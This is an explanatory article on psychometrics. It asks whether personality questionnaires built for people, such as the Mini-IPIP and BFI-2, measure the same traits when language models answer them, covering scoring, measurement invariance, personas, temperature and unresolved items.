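# Whether questionnaires built for people keep their meaning when a language model answers them

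## How a questionnaire score gets its meaning

Personality questionnaires are the usual way to measure how people differ in character. A respondent rates short statements about themselves, and a scoring rule turns the ratings into a number for each of a few traits. Most research uses the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Since at least 2022, researchers have also given these questionnaires to large language models. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field that has grown up around testing them this way.

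In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. For the Big Five, they compared the models' scores with those of 603,322 people who had taken the same 50-item test online. The models generally scored higher than the people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism) and intellect (roughly, openness), and their scores varied less. Shao and colleagues use the human scores as a benchmark for comparing distributions. They do not claim that models and people are psychologically equivalent, or conclude from the scores that a model is more agreeable than most people.

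Whether the step is sound matters for at least three uses of questionnaires with models. Some researchers want to tune a product's character, and *FATE-5* (2026), on controlling the Big Five traits that a model expresses, treats the standard inventories as an important tool for analysing personality in models. Others, concerned with safety, have tested models for Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism, and Shao and colleagues propose their own profiles as an aid to auditing models over time. A third use is to justify replacing human participants with models, and *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) relies on questionnaires to evaluate models in such a role. If the scores do not mean for a model what they mean for a person, a low psychopathy score is no reassurance, and a simulated participant whose average score looks human may be a poor guide to anything else about people.

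Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think the step is a mistake. They compare it to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The display may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Ye and colleagues avoid this objection by using "personality" only for systematic patterns in a model's output, without claiming that a psychological state lies behind them. Even that weaker reading takes its vocabulary and scoring rules from questionnaires made for people, so it helps to know how psychologists make them.

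### From a trait to an instrument

Extraversion is a latent trait, which means that nobody can observe it directly. Psychologists infer it from answers to items, which are individual statements or questions. An instrument is a set of items with its answer options and scoring rules.

*Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) divides scale development into nine steps. The developers first define the trait and its boundaries. They then draw on theory and on interviews with the kind of people who will later answer the questionnaire to write items, aiming for at least twice as many as they plan to keep. Experts judge whether the items cover the trait. Then five to fifteen people think aloud as they work through the draft, so the developers can find phrases that respondents understand differently than intended.

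The developers next give the items to a proper sample from the target population; the usual advice is ten respondents per item, or 200 to 300 in all. They drop items that do not vary with the rest and run a factor analysis, a statistical search for a small number of underlying variables that could account for the correlations among the answers. Each item gets a factor loading on each trait, which measures how strongly the answers depend on that trait. Sühr and colleagues give an example from the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five inventory. In a sample of 470 people, the item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things loaded .60 on openness and no more than .22 on any other trait, which makes it a good item. Squaring .60 shows that openness accounts for about 36% of the variation in answers to it. The developers then check whether the same structure appears in fresh data before they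 turn to reliability and validity.

All of these decisions rest on how people answered. The BFI-2 item earned its place because English-speaking adults who differ in openness also differ in what they reply to it, and nothing in the wording guarantees the same for another kind of respondent. (Psychometricians call the needed condition measurement invariance: respondents with the same trait level give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to.)

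### Scoring one person by hand

*The mini-IPIP scales* (Donnellan, Oswald and colleagues, 2006) introduced the Mini-IPIP, a questionnaire short enough to make the arithmetic easy to follow. It has 20 items, four for each Big Five trait, drawn from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection. Respondents answer on a Likert scale, a row of ordered options, here running from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). The verbal labels are called anchors.

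Two of the four extraversion items are forward-keyed: agreement indicates more of the trait. The other two are reverse-keyed, so agreement indicates less, and the scorer has to recode them before averaging. On a five-point scale the recoded value is 6 minus the answer, which turns 5 into 1, 4 into 2, and leaves 3 alone. Take an imaginary respondent:

| Item | Keying | Answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
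| Am the life of the party | forward | 2 | 2 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Don't talk a lot | reverse | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Keep in the background | reverse | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |

The scored answers sum to 13, and the mean is 3.25. Is that high? The number alone cannot settle it. It needs a norm, the distribution of scores in some reference group. *The development and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese Big Five Personality Inventory-15* includes one for these four items: among 256 respondents the mean was 2.89 and the standard deviation 0.78. The z-score expresses the distance from the group's mean in standard deviations:

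$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}} = \frac{3.25 - 2.89}{0.78} \approx 0.46$$

If scores in the group follow a normal curve, about 68% of members score below a z of 0.46, so the respondent is at the 68th percentile. A scorer who forgot to recode would have calculated a mean of 2.75 and a z of −0.18, put the respondent at the 43rd percentile, and described a slightly outgoing person as slightly reserved.

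Even the correct result, "more extraverted than 68%", supports less than it seems to. The IPIP advises treating any individual score within half a standard deviation of the mean as average, a range that includes about 38% of people and this respondent. It gives no score at which a person becomes an extravert. The IPIP also does not publish norms. *Information about Norms and Data Sets* explains that it is seldom obvious that a researcher's respondents are representative of the population used for a ready-made norm. It recommends comparing respondents with others in the same sample. The 68% result therefore compares this respondent only with 256 particular people.

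### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. One check is to give the same people the same items later. Over a year, the Mini-IPIP extraversion scores correlate at .75 with the earlier ones, the agreeableness scores at .62. A second check needs only one sitting. It looks at internal consistency, how strongly the items vary together, and the usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items,

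$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum s_i^2}{s_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

where $s_i^2$ is the variance of item *i* across respondents and $s_{\text{total}}^2$ the variance of their summed scores. If the items have nothing to do with one another, the variance of the sum equals the sum of the variances and alpha is zero. The more the items rise and fall together from respondent to respondent, the closer it gets to 1.

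When all items have equal variance, alpha depends only on their number and their average correlation $\bar r$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}$$

Among the 256 respondents above, the average correlation between the four extraversion items was .411. This gives an alpha of .736, close to the reported .734. Eight items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of .85, so a high alpha can be due partly to the number of items.

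Alpha depends on both the questionnaire and the population answering it. *Profiling Personality to Predict Athletes' Academic Achievement* cites an alpha of .78 for the extraversion items from the Polish validation of the Mini-IPIP, and reports .56 in its own Ukrainian sample. The two groups answered the same four statements in different translations, but the Ukrainian group's answers were much less consistent with one another.

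A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Sühr and colleagues define this strictly, requiring that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Nobody can check that directly, so psychologists collect indirect evidence, such as whether scores predict something outside the questionnaire. Sibley, Luyten and Purnomo (2011), in *The Mini-IPIP6*, tested a slightly extended version of the Mini-IPIP on a representative sample of 5,562 New Zealanders. Scores predicted the hours people reported spending on socialising, charity work and housework. Baldasaro, Shanahan and Bauer (2013), in *Psychometric Properties of the Mini-IPIP in a Large, Nationally Representative Sample*, recovered the five factors in 15,701 young American adults, but found that four items per trait gave only some degree of this kind of validity.

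A score that is mostly noise cannot be valid, but reliability alone does not make a score valid. If a researcher sets a model always to return its most probable answer, it will normally fill in the form identically a hundred times, but only because of that setting. Shao and colleagues provide better evidence of stability because they left the models' default randomness on. Repeated runs were still so similar that a classifier, given a model's answers and its pattern of non-answers, identified the right model out of nine about 84% of the time. Something in those answers is stable and specific to each model, but it may not be a trait such as agreeableness, and Shao and colleagues themselves call the validity of human instruments in this setting provisional. Alpha cannot settle the question either, because a model's tendency to agree or disagree regardless of an item's content can distort it.

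### Putting the questions to a model

A person who takes the 50-item IPIP test sees a page on which forward- and reverse-keyed items from different traits alternate, with the scoring key left off. The person reads a statement, perhaps thinks back to some actual parties, marks a box and moves on. A model gets something more like this:

> Rate how accurately the statement describes you. Reply with one letter only.
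> Statement: I keep in the background.
> A: Not at all accurate
> B: Slightly accurate
> C: Moderately accurate
> D: Mostly accurate
> E: Very accurate
> Answer:

When a language model answers a questionnaire item about parties, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and software picks one. The model has no experience of parties to draw on, though its training data may include text about them. The researcher must also make several choices that hardly arise with a printed form.

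The meaning of a score depends partly on the wording around the items. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the BFI-2's own instruction and asked for a single letter in reply. Shao and colleagues wrote a much longer preamble, with rules on how an AI system should apply statements about human life to itself and what stance it should answer from. These are arguably two different tests, even where the items are the same.

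Studies also differ in whether the model can see its earlier answers. Shao and colleagues sent each item in a fresh context, with no conversation history. Sühr and colleagues used a shared context, asking the 60 items in their published order and keeping every previous answer in view. A shared context is closer to how a person takes a questionnaire, and it lets an early answer influence later ones. Fresh contexts prevent that influence, but they make every item the first, which never happens to a person filling out a questionnaire.

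Temperature controls how much randomness goes into picking the token. Suppose that for the prompt above the model's probabilities for A to E are .02, .08, .10, .60 and .20. At temperature 1 the software samples from these probabilities, so D appears in 60% of runs. At temperature 0.5 it squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises D's share to 86%. As the temperature approaches zero, D's share approaches 100%.

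A researcher can also read the probabilities directly instead of sampling an answer. With A to E counted as 1 to 5, their weighted average here is 3.88, which recodes to 2.12 on this reverse-keyed item, close to the 2 given by the written answer D. But Ye and colleagues report inconsistencies between token probabilities and forced-choice answers in tests of language processing.

Models also sometimes refuse to answer, or reply that the statement does not apply to them. Sühr and colleagues recorded a refusal as the neutral midpoint, which moves the score towards 3. Shao and colleagues asked up to five times, which few survey researchers would do with a person, and kept the first usable answer. They counted an item as missing only if all five attempts failed.

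The hardest choice is what to count as a respondent. Standard deviations, alphas and factor loadings describe variation between respondents, and a single model does not obviously provide any such variation. Sühr and colleagues ran the BFI-2 on GPT-4 a hundred times at temperature 1 and treated each run as a respondent. The answer to 18 of the 60 items never changed, so they had to drop those items from the factor analysis. Other researchers create variation with persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a described person, and so get hundreds of simulated participants from one model.

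## Measurement invariance, and who counts as the respondent

Psychologists had to deal with unfamiliar respondents long before language models existed. Whenever they take a questionnaire to a new country or age group, they need to know whether its items still work in the same way. The usual definition of what they check for, measurement invariance, comes from the psychometrician William Meredith, who published it in 1993. Sühr and colleagues, who want researchers to apply it to models, write it like this:

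$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

*X* stands for the answers, ξ for the latent trait, *g* for the group and *F* for the probability distribution of the answers. The equation has to hold for every group and every trait level *y*. If a researcher already knows how extraverted a respondent is, learning the respondent's group should not improve the prediction of the answers. One country may be more extraverted than another and score higher, and the questionnaire is still invariant if equally extraverted people in both are equally likely to choose each answer.

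Nobody can observe ξ, so researchers test the condition through a model of how answers arise. The simplest is linear:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

The intercept α is the expected answer to item *i* from someone with ξ = 0, which we can set at the human average. The loading λ is how many scale points the expected answer rises with each unit of the trait. The error ε covers everything else that affects the answer, such as mood or a misread word.

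### Four levels, and how to test them

Groups can match on some of these parameters and differ on others. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) reviews the four levels of invariance that researchers usually distinguish. Each level includes the requirements of the one before.

| Level | What has to match across groups | What researchers may then compare |
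|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items load on which traits | the structure, but no quantities |
| Metric | the loadings λ | how the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | the intercepts α | average trait levels |
| Strict | the variances of the errors ε | average trait levels, and the spread of raw scores |

If the errors are normally distributed, the strict level is equivalent to Meredith's full definition. Most applied studies stop at the scalar level because unequal error variances do not bias comparisons of averages, although they do affect the spread of raw scores and therefore percentiles.

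The standard test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which trait, then fits a configural model, which applies that structure to both groups at once but leaves all parameters free to differ. The researcher then refits the model with the loadings forced to be equal across groups, then the intercepts as well, and finally the error variances. Each constraint makes the fit a little worse. If one makes it much worse, the groups probably differ in the parameters it forced to be equal.

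Two indices of fit appear in nearly every such study. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model does than a baseline in which no items are correlated, and a perfect fit scores 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better:

$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - df}{df\,(N-1)}}$$

where χ² measures the distance between the data and the model's predictions, *df* is the degrees of freedom and *N* the number of respondents. For example, a χ² of 355.45 with 84 degrees of freedom and 322 respondents gives an RMSEA of .100. By common convention a CFI above .90 and an RMSEA below .08 are acceptable. For invariance, the change between steps matters more: the CFI should fall by no more than .010 and the RMSEA rise by no more than .015. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral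 Health Outcomes*, which applies these limits to a dental questionnaire about five-year-olds, notes that there is no consensus on the best indices or cut-offs.

### A difference that is not there

This example, with invented numbers, shows what can go wrong when only the intercepts differ. A person and a model are equally extraverted, at ξ = 0.5, half a standard deviation above the human average. They answer four extraversion items, recoded where necessary, and every loading is 0.6 for both.

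| Item | Person: α + 0.6 × 0.5 | Model: α + 0.6 × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 + 0.3 = 3.2 | 2.9 + 0.3 = 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.9 + 0.3 = 3.2 | 2.9 + 0.3 = 3.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 + 0.3 = 3.2 | 4.1 + 0.3 = 4.4 |
| 4 | 2.9 + 0.3 = 3.2 | 4.1 + 0.3 = 4.4 |
| Mean | 3.2 | 3.8 |

A researcher who scores both means with the human parameters calculates (3.2 − 2.9) / 0.6 = 0.5 for the person and (3.8 − 2.9) / 0.6 = 1.5 for the model. This puts the person at the 69th percentile of trait levels and the model at the 93rd, although they have the same trait level. The error can also hide a real difference. A model with these intercepts and a trait level of −0.5 would average 3.2, the same as the person.

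With enough respondents of each kind, a test of scalar invariance would catch this, since items 3 and 4 are too high for the trait level that items 1 and 2 imply. But some shifts escape the test altogether. Suppose that every intercept is higher for models, by an amount δλ that is proportional to the item's loading. Then

$$\alpha_i + \delta\lambda_i + \lambda_i\xi = \alpha_i + \lambda_i(\xi + \delta)$$

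and the data look exactly as if the models had more of the trait. Had all four of the model's intercepts been 3.5, its mean would still be 3.8, and the scalar test would pass. This is a real worry with chatbots, because a trained habit of choosing whichever answer sounds friendlier could produce something close to it. Passing the scalar test is necessary for comparing averages, but it does not rule out a bias that all the items share.

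### What varies when a model answers

All of this takes for granted a group of respondents who differ from one another. In the linear model, the loading equals the covariance of the item with the trait, divided by the variance of the trait. One model at temperature zero with a fixed prompt gives the same answers every time, so both quantities are zero and the loading has no value. (Strictly, commercial services vary a little even then. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab that produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs at temperature zero, because of the way servers process requests in batches. That is hardly a difference in character.)

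Raising the temperature adds less variation to a model's answers than one might expect. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the BFI-2 at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. At all three settings, the answers to most items never changed. Researchers therefore have to decide where the variation should come from, and that decision determines what they are studying.

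Researchers can treat the model as one individual and give up on estimating loadings. A psychologist treats a client this way, but the test has already been calibrated on a population to which the client belongs. Researchers can still ask whether a person would ever produce the model's pattern of answers. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues compared each model's tendency to agree with statements against that of about a million people. An answer pattern that almost no human gives is evidence against interpreting the score as one would a person's. A human-looking average is much weaker evidence for that interpretation. Sühr and colleagues point out that the human averages on the five traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample. A program that ticked "agree" for every statement would fall within that range, scoring exactly 3 on any scale with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items.

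Another option is to run the questionnaire many times on one model and count each run as a respondent. This cannot work if each item is asked in a fresh context, because the random draw that settles one answer has no influence on the next. The expected correlation between any two items is therefore zero, and there is no common factor to find, however definite the model's character is. If the items share a context, their answers can correlate, because an answer that came up by chance may lead the model to give later answers consistent with it. The researcher then measures how earlier answers influence later ones.

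Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, call it a category error to treat sampling noise between repeated runs of a model as if it were differences between individuals. Doing so also overstates how much evidence there is. Didenko and colleagues put 225 value dilemmas to 20 models, mostly 30 times each, at temperature zero. They calculate that counting every run as an independent observation would turn 225 data points per model into 6,750 and make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Repeated runs are useful mainly for measuring how repeatable a model's answers are.

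Persona prompts supply far more variation. Cipriani and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to impersonate British people of a given age and gender, and in three of four studies also of a given ethnicity. They then compared about 300 simulated respondents with about as many real ones on each of four questionnaires. These are the CFIs at each level:

| Questionnaire | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Strict |
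|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing climate change | .894 | .853 | .762 | .000 |
| Confidence with information technology | .953 | .937 | .906 | .819 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | .980 | .972 | .961 | .000 |
| Anxiety about AI | .962 | .956 | .949 | .390 |

The climate questionnaire failed at the first step. The technology questionnaire passed it, but requiring equal loadings then lowered its CFI by .016, which is over the limit. Cipriani and colleagues count this as partial support for metric invariance because the RMSEA stayed within its own limit. The last two questionnaires reached the scalar level, one of them with a CFI fall of .011 that the researchers accepted as close enough. None reached the strict level, possibly in part because the researchers averaged each simulated answer over three wordings of the prompt, which removes some of the random error that remains in a real person's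 single answer.

Cipriani and colleagues built both of the questionnaires that succeeded. After a panel of experts screened the draft items, the researchers selected items by their factor structure in simulated answers, and only then surveyed real people. They suggest that a model may read items in a standardised way that carries over well to people. The selection may instead have removed the items for which GPT-4o-mini's answers would have fit the factor structure poorly. The two questionnaires developed by other methods, using human data, did worse, and personality inventories are built that way too.

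Even a perfect result would have described the simulated people rather than the model. If a model plays a shy pensioner and scores low on extraversion, the score describes the pensioner. Personas can show whether a model reproduces how people's answers to different questions relate to each other, which is useful for trying out a draft questionnaire, but they do not show that the model can stand in for particular people. On the technology questionnaire, each simulated respondent was matched with a real person of the same age and gender, and the pairs' scores correlated at only .20 to .34.

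The differences between models in a panel come closest to what psychologists mean by individual differences. If models that agree with one extraversion item also tend to agree with the others, the answers reflect something that differs between models, though it may be a response bias. Panels can also show whether models keep their rank order when conditions change. Didenko and colleagues found that the ranking of models on two value dimensions agreed across roles, topics, languages and temperatures more than chance would explain, even though absolute scores moved by over 20% of the scale.

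Finding enough models is difficult. Didenko and colleagues had 20, a tenth of the usual minimum for a factor analysis, and did not draw them at random from any population. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but Sühr and colleagues note that many of them derive from a handful of pre-trained ones. Counting these as separate respondents may therefore overstate how many independent respondents the sample contains and how well it represents models in general.

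A result from one of these designs does not carry over to another. Write the answer of model *m*, playing persona *p*, on run *r*, as a sum:

$$X_{mpr} = \mu + M_m + P_{mp} + R_{mpr}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *M* is the effect of the model, *P* is the effect of the persona and *R* is random variation between runs. Each item has its own version of this equation. Repeated runs show how the items' *R* terms vary together, personas show mainly how the *P* terms do, and a panel of models shows mainly how the *M* terms do. These three patterns need not agree. People show the same kind of mismatch. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, yet any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. If a model has learned from its training data that outgoing people like parties, its answers across personas could have the same structure as people's answers. Its answers to the same items across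 repeated runs in fresh contexts would show no such structure.

### Is exact invariance too high a standard?

Full invariance is rare in human survey data too, according to Leitgöb and colleagues, and if it were an absolute requirement, researchers would have to give up much of what they believe about differences between countries.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), who compare values across cultures, think that requiring invariance is itself the problem. In *Non-invariance?*, they hold that much non-invariance is an arithmetic by-product of scales with a fixed top and bottom. On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance of a group's answers can never exceed (mean − 1) × (5 − mean). A group with a mean of 3 can have a variance of up to 4, but a group with a mean of 4.8 can have a variance of at most 0.76. The second group's answers have little room to vary together, so correlations and loadings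 can change even if everyone understands the items in the same way. *Against the Mainstream*, their later reply to critics, repeats the claim and offers a mathematical proof of it. The claim could also apply to language models, whose scores on several traits Shao and colleagues found to be higher and less varied than people's.

Welzel would instead judge a measure by its links to other variables. Rudnev (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, reproduces an earlier statement of the reasoning that two respondents can reach similar totals through very different mixes of answers. On this view, a score can work like a cost-of-living index, which counts both rent and bread even though their prices need not rise together. Psychometricians call such a measure formative. The linear model above is reflective, meaning that the trait causes the answers, so the items should vary together.

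Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject the formative account of values and argue that Welzel's alternative test is circular, because checking whether a score has the expected links in every country already assumes that the scores are comparable. They also use two examples to try to show that ignoring a failed invariance test can substantially distort conclusions. *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, another reply to Welzel, accepts that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but uses simulations and survey data to argue that a biased measure can still show the links that theory predicts.

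A failed invariance test can also point to a specific difference in how people understand a question. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a study by Katharina Meitinger of national pride in five countries, which reached metric but not scalar invariance. When she asked respondents what they had been thinking of, she found something that an analysis of how they used the ends of the scale would have missed: many Mexicans had taken a question about pride in their social security system to be about public safety, and had answered with violence in mind.

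Welzel and colleagues are right that a failed test alone does not prove that respondents understood the items differently. Some methodologists also accept partial invariance, where as few as two items per trait have equal loadings and intercepts, and others allow small differences that cancel out. But these allowances are for small or isolated failures. In the climate study above, the CFI fell by .132 between the configural and the scalar model, against a limit of .010 per step, and even the configural model had not fitted properly. Welzel's own remedy also requires evidence that scores correlate with the expected behaviour. Researchers have decades of such evidence for people, but they have to collect it from scratch for models, because relying on the human correlations would assume what they are trying to test.

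### The charge of ontological error

In *Position*, Sühr and colleagues go beyond asking for more invariance tests. They argue that treating a model's score as a measurement of the human trait, without validating the test again for models, is an ontological error, meaning a mistake about what kind of thing one is dealing with. One reason is that the loadings were estimated from a human population, to which the model does not belong. The other is that the Big Five summarise regularities in the behaviour of creatures with bodies and social lives, so any regularities in models' behaviour may need different traits to describe them.

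Sühr and colleagues give the example of the BFI-2 item about being inventive, which loads .60 on openness in people. Across a hundred runs of GPT-4 it loaded .25, so openness accounted for about 6% of the variation in the answers instead of 36%. They say the item may measure openness less well in models, or the answers may not follow the human trait structure at all. Either way, they say, the item is unusable.

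A third explanation weakens the example. If GPT-4 had a definite level of openness, that level would be the same in all hundred runs, so there would be no variation in openness for the item to measure and we should expect a low loading. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable, and they report that personas and randomly fixed first answers did not produce invariance either. But neither result shows what the model itself is like, because the first shows that it plays a varied cast of people badly and the second concerns carry-over within one conversation.

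A failed invariance test does not show that a trait is absent. The Mexican respondents presumably had some degree of national pride, but the question failed to measure it. With models, a failure can mean that the items do not work, that the trait is missing, or that the researcher chose the wrong thing to count as a respondent. Passing does not show that a trait is present either. GPT-4o-mini passed at the scalar level on a questionnaire about shame and guilt. It had reproduced how people's answers about shame correlate, and it would be odd to conclude from this that it is ashamed of using AI.

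The definition of invariance prevents a stronger conclusion. Sühr and colleagues explained in 2023 that invariance is a property of a test within a population whose members all have the trait. Whether models have the trait is in dispute. If a model has no extraversion, there is no latent variable ξ for its answers to depend on, but the software will still estimate loadings.

It remains true that a score on a human test does not, without further work, show that a model has the human trait, and this is enough to undermine many published interpretations. "Ontological error" implies something stronger, that we already know models are the wrong kind of thing to have personality, as we know that a robot arm has no pulse. Whether they are depends on what personality means. *Position* uses a definition from human psychology, in which personality consists of differences in how people think, feel and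 behave, and a model without feelings would meet that definition only in part. If personality just means stable differences in behaviour, models may well have it, and whether those differences line up with the Big Five is an empirical question.

Researchers can run one kind of test on models that they cannot run on people. Sühr and colleagues, who hold that a measure is valid only if the trait causes the answers, point out that researchers can change a model's training data, parameters or context and see how its scores change. Suppose further training that included nothing like a questionnaire made a model more outgoing in ordinary conversations and also raised its scores on extraversion items. That would be some evidence that the items track a disposition in the model. If its scores rose but its conversations stayed the same, the training would only have changed how the model answers questionnaires.

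## Whether the items make sense when a model answers

Invariance tests require answers, but psychologists also check a questionnaire's content validity before anyone fills it in. The items should be relevant to the trait in the group being measured, and together they should cover the whole trait. Both requirements depend on the group. An item about school dances may be a good sign of extraversion in teenagers but useless in a nursing home. Ten items about parties would be relevant for most adults but wouldn't cover all of extraversion, because extraverts also tend to talk a lot and take charge.

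The evidence comes mainly from experts. In a common procedure, each expert rates every item's relevance from 1 to 4, and the item's content validity index is the share of experts who gave it a 3 or a 4. If seven of nine experts rate an item that highly, its index is .78, a customary minimum. Nobody has to answer the questionnaire, so researchers can apply the procedure to models without first deciding what counts as a respondent.

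Critics of personality tests for models often point to particular items. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) cites "I like to go to parties" as an item that presupposes a body or a will. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, object to "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around". *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), which develops a questionnaire for conversational agents, gives "keeps things neat and tidy" as an example of a human item that does not transfer to machines. But other items transfer fairly well. Anyone who has worked with a chatbot for an afternoon could rate whether it "is talkative" or "does a thorough job". Both items are in the part of the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the predecessor of the BFI-2, that *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reprints.

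A few months after their first paper, the same researchers assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories in *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026). The original items, written for people, did not reach sufficient content validity, but items adapted for language models could. An adapted item is a new item, so the human norms no longer apply to it. Adaptation also doesn't guarantee a useful test. When Zierahn and colleagues gave the best of the five inventories to 244 models, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores.

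Items about emotion can produce a normal-looking score that is misleading. A respondent with no moods, answering truthfully on a scale from 1 to 5, would strongly disagree that it is "depressed, blue", which scores 1 on neuroticism. It would also strongly disagree that it "is relaxed, handles stress well", because it has no stress to handle. That item is reverse-keyed, so the answer scores 6 − 1 = 5. The mean of the two items is 3, close to an average person's score. Whether language models have anything like moods is disputed, but the scoring problem applies to any respondent that lacks them.

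### What "agree" could mean

When a person agrees with "I am the life of the party", we normally take the answer as a self-description, though it may be exaggerated. The same answer from a language model can be read in at least four ways.

The answer might also be a self-description. According to *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023), people usually answer such items by recalling similar situations and imagining what they would do in new ones. A model has no memories of parties to draw on, but it might have some knowledge of its own habits when the item is "does a thorough job". Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, cite earlier evidence that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can predict it.

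Their own results, on moods, are less encouraging. For each of eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, they found a direction in the model's internal activations that separates text written in a happy role from text written in a sad one, and they did the same for interest, focus and impulsivity. They ran 100 conversations per model and, after every reply, asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was. Even where ratings rose reliably with the internal measure, the measure taken before the question explained only about 2% of the variation in them. Asking the question shifted the internal measure by a median of three standard deviations, and the ratings changed little when the question was about the user instead of the model.

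Pushing the activations along one of these directions moved the rating as expected in 25 of 32 cases, so the ratings were not arbitrary. These results all concern passing states in fairly small models, and a lasting habit such as thoroughness may be easier to report.

A model that answers "agree" might instead be predicting the most probable way to continue a half-completed form. This is the obvious interpretation for models not trained as chatbots. Song, Gupta and colleagues gave several such models about 1,000 statements in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023). GPT-NeoX-20B chose "very accurate" for 99% of them, although they included opposites such as "love to daydream" and "dislike changes". Chat models respond more to an item's content, but their training data probably include published personality tests and discussions of how to score them, so they too may be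 completing a familiar text.

The answer could also reflect how the model was trained to present itself. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) links the idealised answers of many models to fine-tuning that makes them helpful and inoffensive. Such an answer may still be true, because the training that makes a model claim to be thorough may also make it thorough, but the claim alone is poor evidence of that.

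Finally, the model may be answering for people in general. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) finds coherent and fairly stable profiles in models but concedes that these may reflect common patterns in language rather than psychological states. If so, "agree" means something like "people who write about themselves tend to say yes to this".

These readings predict different answers to some items. If a model is giving a trained self-presentation, it should firmly deny being "depressed, blue" in every language. If it is answering for people in general, its response should be closer to the middle of human responses and shift with the language of the question. If it is describing itself accurately, it would probably decline the items about parties and answer the one about thorough work. So we can learn more about what an answer means from refusals and translations than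 from another set of averages.

### Refusals and unanswered items

Shao and colleagues kept track of the items for which they never got a usable answer. They put all 157 items to each model five times in English and five times in Chinese. Of the 14,130 answers, 13.32% remained unresolved after up to five attempts each. The rate depended heavily on the scale:

| Scale | Unresolved |
|---|---|
| Extraversion (a Jungian type test) | 35.56% |
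| Emotional stability | 27.44% |
| Loyalty | 26.67% |
| Extraversion (Big Five) | 24.89% |
| Conscientiousness | 22.00% |
| Purity | 21.67% |
| Dominance | below 3.4% |
| Sadistic impulse | below 3.4% |

Shao and colleagues point out that the scales with high rates of unresolved items call for self-description, emotion or identification with a group. Sadistic impulse does not fit this account very well. Its items are about enjoying other people's pain, so they presuppose feelings as much as the emotional stability items do. A respondent without feelings could truthfully deny both enjoying cruelty and often feeling blue. Yet the models answered nearly every item about cruelty and left more than a quarter of the emotional stability items unresolved. This is likely because safety training gives them a ready answer about cruelty, whether or not the item applies to them.

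The effect of language is also hard to explain if a non-answer is a judgement that the item does not apply to an AI system, because the model is an AI system whichever language the questionnaire is in. All nine models left more items unresolved in English than in Chinese, with averages of 17.16% and 9.48%. For Kimi-K2, the rates were 34.06% and 6.45%. Closely related models also differed sharply. Gemini-2.5-Flash left 16.84% of items unresolved, while the smaller Flash-Lite left 1.94%.

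The total of 13.32% counts all unresolved answers, including refusals, empty replies and replies in the wrong format, so it is not an estimate of how many items fail to apply. The instructions also invited non-answers by telling the models to use N/A where an item had "no stable AI analogue", and the retries then removed many of them. If a model replied N/A to an item 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, it would do so on all five attempts in only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of cases.

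Shao and colleagues calculated each trait score by averaging the remaining items. This does little harm in a human survey if people skip questions at random, but here the missing answers depend on what the items are about. Of the four extraversion items in the Mini-IPIP, only the two forward-keyed ones mention parties, so a model that declined those would be scored on the two reverse-keyed items alone. The imaginary respondent who averaged 3.25 across all four items would rise to 3.5, from the 68th to the 78th percentile of the 256 people in the norm sample. A respondent who answered "mostly accurate" to everything would drop from 3 to 2, from the 56th percentile to the 13th.

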